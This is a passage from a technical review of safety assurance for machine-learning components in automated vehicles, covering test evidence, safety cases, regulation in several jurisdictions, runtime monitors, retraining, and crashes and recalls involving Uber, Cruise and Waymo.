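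The team concluded that SMIRK met every requirement. For the last row, the team compared the result with a limit of 3%. But under the written requirement, at most 1% of sequences may have more than one miss, and SMIRK with its safety cage exceeds that limit.

A more serious problem is that SMIRK misses one type of pedestrian, the construction worker, too often. Within 80 metres, the cage cut false detections from 330 to 23 but raised missed pedestrians from 210 to 2,972. Of the 2,762 additional misses, 2,546 were images of the construction worker, all within 50 metres. Each figure appears in about 29,000 images at that distance, so SMIRK missed the worker in almost 9% of them. Although SMIRK meets the 7% limit on average, it exceeds it for a person who is especially likely to be standing on a road. This is probably because the autoencoder had learned from three figures in ordinary clothes.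 The team's log of known weaknesses includes distant children and partly visible pedestrians, but not the worker.

The tests of the whole system did not reveal this either. The team reduced 2,430 combinations of conditions to 25 scenarios that cover every pair of conditions, and ran each one twice, the second time with slightly different values. SMIRK braked in all 50 runs, but only four of the 25 scenarios involved the worker. Even a random sample of 50 runs without a failure could only rule out a failure rate above about 6%.

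The SMIRK team openly published the system's limits. All pedestrians shared one radar signature and all simple shapes shared another, which may have made the two easier to tell apart than on a real road. The background hardly varied. The cage does not work within 10 metres, and SMIRK is not designed for people sitting or lying on the road. The industrial partners were so wary of liability that the team removed most of the record of who had contributed what. A manufacturer could hardly do that, since an assessor needs to know who is responsible for each decision.

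### A stop-sign detector under ISO/PAS 8800

Hawkins applied ISO/PAS 8800 to a component that detects road signs in Britain. The five parts of the safety argument cover the safety requirements, their translation into measures for the model, the data, the choice of model and its verification.

To derive the detection requirement, engineers start with the number of stop signs that a car may miss in 1,000 miles and divide it by the number it will encounter. They then consider how many frames the driving software needs and how far away the car must start braking. The resulting requirement is to detect a sign in 95% of frames within 80 metres. A second requirement limits false detections, and a third is that the detector must locate a sign to within 1.2 metres.

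Hawkins then combines the three requirements into one figure, a mean average precision of at least 0.90, which must hold over defined ranges of rain, fog, glare, light, and how obscured or damaged the sign is. Average precision summarises how many signs a detector finds, and how many of its detections are correct, over all confidence thresholds. Hawkins says developers must justify the figure by showing that it satisfies all three requirements.

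Passing the average precision test does not guarantee that a detector meets the first requirement, which is to find the sign in 95% of frames. A detector that finds the sign in 90% of frames with no false detections, but misses it in the other 10% at every confidence threshold, has an average precision of 0.90. It passes the test despite falling short of 95%. A minimum average precision above 0.95 would exclude this case, but keeping the 95% requirement as a separate test would be simpler.

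The data come from about 52,000 images of 43 types of sign, recorded in Germany. The developers remove signs that do not exist in Britain, merge rare wildlife warnings into one class and leave out surplus speed limits. One requirement is that the data include samples of every viable combination of conditions. The table of conditions allows 4 · 4 · 4 · 3 · 3 · 3 = 1,728 combinations, or 74,304 if every type of sign must appear in each, more than the number of images. The developers find too few images of heavy rain and add synthetic ones.

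From many trained candidates, the developers choose the model with the best compromise between missed and false detections. Other people then assemble the verification data, including extra images of extreme conditions. Fog is a particular concern, and the detector should be no worse in it than a competent driver. In a test with artificial haze, the chosen model keeps a precision of 0.9 up to a haze level of 0.5. To show that it is no worse than a driver, the developers would also have to measure how well people recognise signs in the same haze.

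The example goes through the process once, but a real project would repeat it many times. For instance, the developers might restrict the car to lighter fog after the fog test. The example shows well how each document leads to the next, and an assessor can trace the fog test back to a hazard. However, an argument can be traceable and still contain an invalid step, and here the step from 95% of frames to a precision of 0.90 does not follow.

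### From test results to risk on the road

The hardest step in both examples is inferring accidents from results on images. A detector that works in 95% of frames may still miss one sign in twenty completely. If a car encounters 50 stop signs in 1,000 miles and is allowed to miss only one (2%), a detector that misses one in twenty would miss an average of 2.5. Another detector with the same test result could easily meet the target if its misses were scattered across frames of different signs.

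False detections raise the same problem. Hawkins appears to intend the detector to be right in 99% of frames without a stop sign. At ten frames per second, that would allow a false detection every ten seconds on average. The requirement makes sense only if other software reliably filters out single errors, so the safety case must include evidence about that software.

Detection errors in images can also overstate the danger. SMIRK's developers counted a detection as false if its box overlapped too little with the correct one. Some of these boxes contained part of a real pedestrian, so braking would have been right. But SMIRK detected the pedestrian immediately in all 25 scenarios, and the car still hit the pedestrian in two of them. In one, the pedestrian started 20 metres ahead and ran towards the car, which was travelling at 58 km/h and had hardly slowed down before the impact. In the other,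 braking reduced the speed from 40 to 11 km/h. Both scenarios counted as passed because the requirement was only to start braking.

A team can make this step smaller by counting the failures that matter on the road, such as missing a stop sign completely. To show with 95% confidence that a detector misses fewer than 2% of stop signs, the team needs to test it on 149 separate signs without a complete miss. This is feasible, even for each important type of weather, but the limits on missed pedestrians are much lower and require far more encounters.

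SMIRK's results come from eight figures in a simulator, and camera images taken in Germany are only indirect evidence about British roads. The safety case must therefore include a separate claim that the test conditions represent the ODD, and this claim often rests on expert judgement.

### Assurance 2.0 and counter-evidence

Bloomfield and Rushby's Assurance 2.0 framework requires developers to look for reasons their argument might be wrong. Developers record each objection, called a defeater, in the safety case and must either refute it or explicitly accept the remaining risk. This is meant to counter the tendency to collect only evidence that confirms the claim.

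Chen and colleagues describe five permitted steps in such an argument. Developers can make a claim more specific, replace it with another claim, break it into parts, calculate a result or bring in evidence. A side claim states why each step is valid. When Hawkins replaces the 95% requirement with a precision of 0.90, the side claim would be that any detector with that precision also meets the 95% requirement. The detector that never finds 10% of signs is a defeater that refutes this side claim. In SMIRK's case, "the safety cage rejects people in unusual clothes" would have been a useful defeater, because the results needed to check it already existed.

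The goal of Assurance 2.0 is "indefeasible confidence", which means that no credible new information would change the conclusion. This is very hard to achieve for a trained model, because a test in a new city could always reveal another weakness. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that measuring confidence, managing the remaining doubts and handling defeaters are still difficult in practice under Assurance 2.0. The framework has no formula for deciding how many unresolved doubts are too many.

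Their own contribution is a way to search for missing arguments. They divide the work on a self-driving car into requirements, verification and validation, and the period after deployment, and split each phase into its development steps. For every step, they go through six headings from manufacturing quality control: people, machines, methods, materials, measurement and environment. Spreadsheet templates record the claims so that software can later draw the diagrams.

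This list makes a team less likely to overlook a whole subject, such as annotator training, but it cannot guarantee that the claims under each heading are the right ones. A team could report an average miss rate under "measurement" without ever checking the rate for construction workers.

### China's mandatory standard

Regulators increasingly ask for a safety case, though they differ in how much testing they do themselves. China approved its first mandatory standard for Level 3 and Level 4 systems, GB 44721-2026, on 30 July 2026, and it takes effect on 1 July 2027. According to the industry ministry's statement, carried in 内蒙古新闻网's *《智能网联汽车 自动驾驶系统安全要求》强制性国家标准正式发布* (2026), a system must drive at least as safely as a competent, attentive driver and not expose anyone to unreasonable risk.

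Inspectors examine the product's safety file and the manufacturer's safety processes, which must include risk management. An independent laboratory then runs confirmation tests in simulation, on a track and on the road. The manufacturer must also explain the system's abilities and limits to users, but the ministry's statement does not require an explanation of how a model reaches its decisions and sets no requirements for training data.

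The ministry's statement does not mention functional safety standards either. GB 44721-2026 replaces a recommended standard, *GB/T 44721-2024* (2024), which lists GB/T 34590, China's version of ISO 26262, among the documents whose content forms part of its requirements. Such a reference in a mandatory standard can make an otherwise voluntary standard binding. The statement does not show whether GB 44721-2026 keeps the reference to GB/T 34590.

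According to *Chinese Automated Driving Standards* (2026), an online guide, China's automotive standards committee published six drafts of more specific guidance on AI for comment on 10 November 2026. The guidance would not be mandatory. It covers, among other subjects, the development of end-to-end models, the testing of systems that use them, and AI risk assessment.

### The United Nations and the European Union

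In June 2026 the United Nations adopted rules for automated driving systems in two forms. UN Regulation No. 185 is for countries that approve vehicle types before sale and recognise each other's approvals. Global Technical Regulation No. 26 also suits countries with other systems, which have to write it into their own law.

The proposal for the global regulation, summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), requires a safety management system, tests in simulation, on tracks and on roads, a safety case, and monitoring after release. The safety case must contain claims, arguments and evidence, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems*. According to GlobalAutoRegs, Japan's representative told a UN session that the rules rely more on these elements than on strict tests with pass/fail criteria. An authority therefore has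 to judge whether the test results support the manufacturer's claim about risk.

The summary of the proposal does not mention training data or model explanations, and it does not require ISO 26262 or ISO/PAS 8800. A manufacturer can still use both standards to build its safety case. On 22 October 2026, the Netherlands proposed regulating AI more directly, through a management system that would cover data, model development, verification and changes. GlobalAutoRegs describes it as aligned with ISO 26262 and ISO 21448. The Dutch proposal would avoid separate test procedures for AI, so it too would leave the manufacturer to justify what performance is required.

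*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426*, last consolidated on 24 March 2026, sets the EU's type-approval rules for fully automated vehicles. Authorities examine the manufacturer's safety concept, including its hazard and risk analysis, and audit its safety management system. ISO 26262 is one way to carry out that analysis. The manufacturer would also have to justify its training data and any explanations in the safety concept.

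### The United States and Britain

The United States has no federal type approval. Manufacturers certify that their own vehicles meet the federal safety standards, and the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration can require a recall if a vehicle proves unsafe. The federal standards do not require a HARA, evidence about training data or an explanation of a model, and both ISO 26262 and ISO/PAS 8800 are voluntary. Individual states decide whether driverless services may operate, and some, such as California, require permits. The UN's global regulation does not apply in the United States unless the federal government adopts it. According to *Chinese Automated Driving Standards*, the United States has nevertheless joined China, the EU, Britain and others in asking for a mandate to develop the UN rules further, with final drafts due by January 2029.

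Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 allows the government to authorise self-driving vehicles. The safety principles for authorisation must aim to make these vehicles at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. The Act itself sets no requirements for training data, hazard analysis or explanations, and does not make either ISO document compulsory. In June 2025 the government planned to put the Act fully into effect in the second half of 2027. Until then, the permit route that opened in May 2026 allows driverless taxi services on a smaller scale.

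## Monitoring, retraining and failures after release

Approval covers one version of the software, tested under conditions its developers anticipated. On the road, a trained model will encounter other conditions and make errors. The rest of the car has to keep those errors from causing harm, and the manufacturer has to find them and correct the model.

### Designs that contain a model's errors

If a team cannot make an ML component reliable enough on its own, it can build other components around it. Salay and Czarnecki describe several such designs, using pedestrian detection as the example.

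| Design | How it works | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Ensemble | Several types of model vote on whether an object is a pedestrian | They may all make the same error |
| Safety envelope | A programmed detector looks for obstacles of any kind, and the car must avoid them all. The trained model only improves the driving within that limit | The programmed detector can also miss things |
| Conservative fallback | If the model's confidence is low, a simple rule takes over | The model may be wrong and confident |
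| Gated architecture | A program decides the cases that a partial specification covers and passes the rest to the model | The specification may have exceptions, such as a mannequin |

The stated aim of the safety envelope is a zero error rate, which is impossible if the sensor can mistake a drain cover for a car. The envelope also works only if engineers can specify the safety requirement completely, which they can do for "avoid all obstacles" but not for "give way to people who are about to cross".

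The conservative fallback adapts the Simplex architecture from control engineering. Pedestrians can change direction suddenly, so a car should identify them and leave them more room. When the detector's confidence is low, the fallback treats any object less than 8 feet (2.4 m) tall as a pedestrian. A car that always applied this rule would slow down for every litter bin, but doing so occasionally is acceptable. If the detector misses a person completely, it produces no confidence value, and the fallback helps only if another component, such as a lidar, has detected something there.

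### Why two models may be little better than one

Suppose two models each miss one pedestrian in 1,000, and the car brakes if either detects the person. Write *p* for the miss rate and *ρ* for the correlation between the misses. The probability that both miss the same pedestrian is

*p*² + *ρ* · *p* · (1 − *p*)

| Correlation | Both models miss |
|---|---|
| 0 (independent) | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 0.001 | 1 in 500,000 |
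| 0.01 | 1 in 91,000 |
| 0.1 | 1 in 9,900 |
| 1 | 1 in 1,000 |

If two models each miss one pedestrian in 1,000, a correlation of 0.1 between their errors makes them both miss the same pedestrian about 100 times as often as independent models would. This correlation can arise because some pedestrians are harder to detect than others. Suppose 1% of pedestrians are hard to see, each model misses a tenth of them, and neither misses anyone else. Each model then misses one pedestrian in 1,000 overall. Even if their errors on the hard cases are independent, both miss 1% of those cases, which is one pedestrian in 10,000. If their errors were independent across all pedestrians, both would miss only one in a million.

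Salay and Czarnecki note that a team can vary both the type of model and the training data. But in their example of an ensemble, different types of model learn from the same data, so if that data had too few examples of pedestrians at night, all the models would be affected.

A test too small to confirm the one-in-a-million figure can still reveal strong dependence between the models. If their misses have a correlation of 0.1, both models should miss the pedestrian in about three of 30,000 independent encounters, and the team has a 95% chance of seeing this happen at least once. At a correlation of 0.01, that chance is only 28%, although joint misses would still be 11 times as frequent as with independent models. Braking whenever either model detects a pedestrian also increases unnecessary braking. If each model causes one unnecessary braking in 100 hours, the pair could cause one in 50 hours.

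### Runtime monitors

When a runtime monitor detects a problem, it triggers a safe response. One kind of monitor estimates the model's uncertainty, for example from the disagreement among several networks. Another kind detects out-of-distribution inputs, which differ from the training data. It can compare the network's internal activations with those produced by the training images, or use an autoencoder like the one in SMIRK, the simulated emergency brake. A monitor can also check outputs against a partial specification, such as the maximum height of a pedestrian.

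Statistical constraints can reveal changes that no single image would show. For example, if a fleet detects far fewer children than expected from the known distribution of pedestrian heights, either fewer children are near the cars or the detector has begun to miss them.

Every monitor needs a threshold, which trades missed problems against false alarms. SMIRK's autoencoder caught 93% of false detections but rejected almost 9% of the images of the construction worker within 50 metres. Yu and colleagues used a language model to compare a driving model's text with its path. It caught seven of nine unsafe paths but also flagged a fifth of the safe ones. With only nine unsafe paths in the sample, its true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere between 40% and 97%. Neither monitor's result is good enough for a driverless car. After a change of conditions, Patel and Jung's lidar detectors could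 also keep wrong detections within 1% only by discarding most of the correct ones.

False alarms are a problem because unfamiliar inputs are rare. Suppose a monitor catches 95% of them and wrongly flags 5% of ordinary images. At ten frames per second, a car records 36,000 frames an hour. If one in 1,000 is unfamiliar, the monitor correctly flags 34 frames and wrongly flags about 1,800, so fewer than 2% of its alarms are justified. Waiting for several alarms in a row removes isolated false alarms, but it delays the response and doesn't remove those caused by something that stays in view, such as an unusual building.

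Practitioners have trouble specifying monitors. In Heyn and colleagues' ten interviews, five people said they struggled to define suitable measures or limits and did not know how a model's confidence related to its being correct. Four could see only a model's inputs and outputs, so they could not work out how it might fail. One of these four said the supplier had chosen not to disclose the details. The same engineer said that a second check lowers the share of true detections, and that a monitor must either use little memory and computing power or run on a separate device.

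### The monitor's own ASIL and test data

Part 9 of ISO 26262 lets a team split a safety requirement between two sufficiently independent elements. An ASIL D requirement can become two requirements at ASIL B, or one at ASIL D and one at QM. Developers who cannot show that a neural network meets a high ASIL may therefore want to rate the network QM and give the whole ASIL to a monitor. Salay and Czarnecki describe this design, in which the monitor switches the function off when it detects an error.

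Assigning the ASIL to the monitor works only if the monitor can meet it. A program that compares the detector's output with a radar measurement can meet the software rules in Part 6. An autoencoder is another trained network with no complete specification, so assigning it the ASIL creates the same problem in the monitor. One interviewed engineer objected to moving safety from the model to the monitor and thought the two should provide it together. Another pointed out that a QM network must not be able to disturb an ASIL-rated monitor, for example by overwriting its memory or delaying its messages.

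The monitor also needs its own test data. The team uses ordinary images to measure how often it raises false alarms, and unfamiliar ones to measure how often it misses a problem. To claim with 95% confidence that the monitor misses fewer than 1% of one kind of unfamiliar input, such as snow, the team needs 299 independent examples without a miss. The team cannot collect examples of inputs nobody has thought of, so the detection rate applies only to the kinds it chose to test. Tests with a more varied set of people might have exposed the SMIRK monitor's problem with work clothes before anyone set the threshold.

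Switching the function off is not always safe. A driver can take over from a lane-keeping assistant, but a driverless car has to stop somewhere, and a sudden stop in a motorway lane is itself a hazard.

### Collecting hard cases and retraining

Many developers use data from their fleets to improve the model in a loop that Abbaspour and colleagues call a data flywheel. Cars or servers flag likely errors, annotators relabel the images, and the developers retrain the model and send it to the cars over the air. Rivian, for example, collects lidar data from customers' cars. Waymo's Critic flags poor driving, which the company reproduces in simulation for reinforcement learning.

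Finding the errors is the difficult step. Salay and Czarnecki suggest collecting inputs on which the classifier has low confidence. Confidence is commonly measured as the distance from the decision boundary, the border between "pedestrian" and "not a pedestrian" in the model's internal representation. They warn that this measure becomes less reliable for rare inputs, which developers most want to collect. For example, if a detector confidently classifies a person in a costume as a statue, the image would not be collected.

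Other signals do not depend on the model's confidence estimates. If a car first detects a pedestrian at 15 metres on an open road, the person was almost certainly visible earlier, so software can search the preceding frames for misses. Disagreement between camera and lidar, hard braking and interventions by a supervising driver can also help find errors. None of these signals reveals a person whom every sensor missed and the car passed without incident, so the manufacturer still needs to label a random sample of ordinary driving.

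The new images need the same checks for label errors, leaks and coverage as the old ones. A fleet also collects most of its data in conditions where it already drives, so a fleet that avoids heavy rain will not provide images of it.

### What survives a new set of weights

Part 8 of ISO 26262 requires a controlled process for every change. Someone requests the change and gives a reason, the team analyses its effect on safety and on existing work products, and an authorised person decides whether to go ahead. The team then repeats the affected verification and records the result. For conventional software, engineers can often limit retesting to the parts that depend on the changed lines. But retraining can change every weight in the network, so it could affect any output.

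Not all the earlier evidence is lost, however. If the function and its ODD stay the same, the position is roughly this:

| Evidence | After retraining |
|---|---|
| HARA and safety goals | Still valid, unless the fleet has revealed a new hazard |
| Dataset requirements | Still valid, with additions for the new cases |
| Audits of labels | Valid for the old images only |
| Hardware tests | Valid if the new network needs no more memory or time |
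| Miss rates, robustness tests and explanations | The team has to produce them again |
| Thresholds of runtime monitors | The team has to check them, because confidence values may have shifted |
| Miles driven | Evidence about the old version |

A comparison of the two versions can recover some of the lost test evidence. Define an error as a missed or false pedestrian, and a difference as a pedestrian that only one version reports. The new version can be wrong only in scenes where the old one was also wrong or where the two differ, so

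new error rate ≤ old error rate + rate of differences

Developers can count the differences between the two versions' outputs without labelling images. Suppose earlier tests showed that the old version's error rate was below 1 in 1,000 by day, and the two versions agree on all of 3,000 independent daytime scenes from the fleet. The rate of differences is then also below 1 in 1,000, so the new version's error rate is below 2 in 1,000. Each of the two results has 95% confidence, so the conclusion has at least 90%. This comparison is most useful for conditions in which the update should not change the detector's output. If the developers retrained the detector to find more people at night, the versions should differ at night, and the developers need new labelled tests to determine whether the differences are improvements.

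ISO/PAS 8800 covers retraining and renewed approval but leaves each project to set the required performance, so it does not specify how much retesting an update needs. A manufacturer that updates its model every few weeks has to decide this in advance, or it will be tempted to retest only as much as the schedule allows.

### Uber's test car in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) published its findings in 2019 in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian*.

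Uber's test car detected the pedestrian 5.6 seconds before the impact. At about 70 km/h, it was then roughly 110 metres away and could have stopped in about 24 metres by braking at 8 m/s². But the software classified her in turn as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicycle. Each time the classification changed, it discarded her earlier positions when predicting her path, so it did not recognise that she was steadily crossing the road. When it identified the danger, 1.2 seconds before the impact, it suppressed braking for one second. Uber had added this delay to prevent false alarms from causing abrupt manoeuvres.

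The clearest gap is in the hazard analysis. The NTSB found that the design did not account for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk, and it criticised Uber's procedures for assessing risk. The delay also made the car depend on its human operator in an emergency, and Uber had switched off the Volvo's own emergency braking so that the two systems would not interfere with each other.

There were also failures in operation. The operator was looking at a phone, which the NTSB named as the probable cause. Uber supervised its operators poorly and had reduced their number from two per car to one. The classifications may have changed because the training data lacked people with bicycles, but the report does not describe the data well enough to establish this. Although better data might have prevented the changes, software that kept a moving object's track could have braked without identifying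 the object.

### Cruise's robotaxi in San Francisco

On 2 October 2023, a car with a human driver hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise taxi. The taxi braked but hit her and stopped. It then tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet (6 metres).

In a November 2023 recall report to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), Cruise said the software had wrongly classified the crash as a side collision, for which the programmed response was to leave the traffic lane. The car therefore pulled over when the safe response would have been to stay still. This maneuver, meant as a safety measure, caused additional injuries.

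A HARA could have included the hazard "car moves off with a person underneath", but the public record does not show whether Cruise's did. Exponent, an engineering firm that analysed the crash for Cruise's lawyers, found that the woman's legs were visible to a side camera throughout. The software detected them briefly but did not classify or track them. A gap in the training data may explain this, since few recordings would show a person partly under the car, but Exponent's findings do not show what the training set contained.

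Cruise estimated that a similar collision with a risk of serious injury could occur once every 10 million to 100 million miles. Ordinary test driving would be unlikely to reveal such a case, so the developers would have had to think of it or simulate it. The failures in operation came after the collision, and California suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October, partly because it found that the company had misrepresented safety information.

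### Waymo's taxis and stopped school buses

In the United States, drivers generally have to stop for a school bus flashing its red lights, because children may be crossing. In autumn 2025, Waymo's taxis began driving on too early after stopping for such buses. Waymo describes the problem in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which covers 3,067 vehicles.

The cars had a feature that kept them from blocking priority vehicles, including school buses. While a car waited for a bus, the software could classify it as blocking the bus and make it drive on to clear the road. The feature existed before the release of 20 August 2025, but it caused this behaviour only after that release changed how the software predicted other road users' intentions. A test of the predictions alone might have shown an improvement. Finding the fault would have required analysing how the new predictions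 affected every feature that used them.

Waymo deployed the release widely in mid-September, and its monitoring recorded the first known event on 22 September. Engineers found the cause in October, and Waymo updated all the cars between 5 and 17 November. By then the police had issued 12 citations related to the fault, but there had been no collisions. NHTSA put the fleet's driving at about two million miles a week when it opened an investigation in October, so the rate over seven weeks was roughly one citation per 1.2 million miles. At that rate, a one-million-mile trial of the release would have had more than a 40% chance of producing no citations. Counting encounters with stopped school buses in a trial would have been far more informative than counting miles.

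The problem continued after the update. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describes an event in Austin, Texas, on 12 January 2026. An empty Waymo car stopped for a bus and sent a remote assistant the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant, a person serving as the fallback, wrongly answered "No", and the car passed the bus while its stop arms were still out. Five cars with human drivers also passed it. The NTSB has not determined the cause, and its preliminary account does not explain why the assistant gave the wrong answer.

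By late January, the Austin school district had recorded 23 violations, and Education Week (2026) reported that districts there and in Atlanta had asked Waymo not to offer rides while children were travelling to and from school. *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (Claims Journal, 2026) reports that NHTSA began in November to examine whether the recall had worked, because most of the violations occurred after the update. *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions* (St-Pierre, 2026) reports Waymo's reply that it had received no school bus citation since March. The lack of citations is consistent with an improvement, but a violation leads to a citation only if somebody records and reports it.

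A hazard analysis should find conflicts like the one between clearing the way and staying stopped. The recall report does not show whether Waymo had analysed this one. It also does not describe the training data or indicate whether the new prediction method involved retraining, so outsiders cannot tell whether a gap in the data contributed.

### Closed freeway lanes and flooded roads

Two other Waymo recalls in 2026 show how much the available record varies. On 20 April, an empty car came to a flooded section of a road with a 40 mph (64 km/h) speed limit. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the car detected the water, slowed down and drove on. Detection therefore worked, and the fault was in the car's response. On the same day, Waymo restricted where and when its cars could drive, using weather controls and map changes. Narrowing the ODD this way is much faster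 than retraining and leaves the model unchanged.

The problem with closed freeway lanes is harder to attribute. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) lists six events in Phoenix in April, when cars drove past ramp-closure signs, and seven in the San Francisco Bay Area on 18 May, when cars drove between cones into lanes under construction. Twelve of the 13 events happened on two days. Cars with the same software tend to make the same mistake at the same closure, so a fleet can go from no known problem to several failures within hours.

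Waymo said the cause was giving too much priority to other hazards "and/or failing to recognize the construction zone". Failing to recognise a zone could result from a lack of training images, while wrong priorities suggest a gap in the hazard analysis or the planning software. The recall report does not include the number of events with each cause.

The remedy addressed both causes and made the cars slow down when they might be in a construction zone. Waymo resumed freeway driving on 25 June. Between 1 October and 9 November, its cars entered closed lanes 11 more times, again without collisions or injuries (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*). California banned the cars from its freeways from 11 November because of an "imminent hazard to public safety" (Paoletto, 2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*). Waymo also stopped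 using freeways in its other markets.

Waymo then recalled all 4,488 of its driverless vehicles. At the end of November, it had no final remedy for the closed lanes and was keeping its cars off freeways in the meantime.
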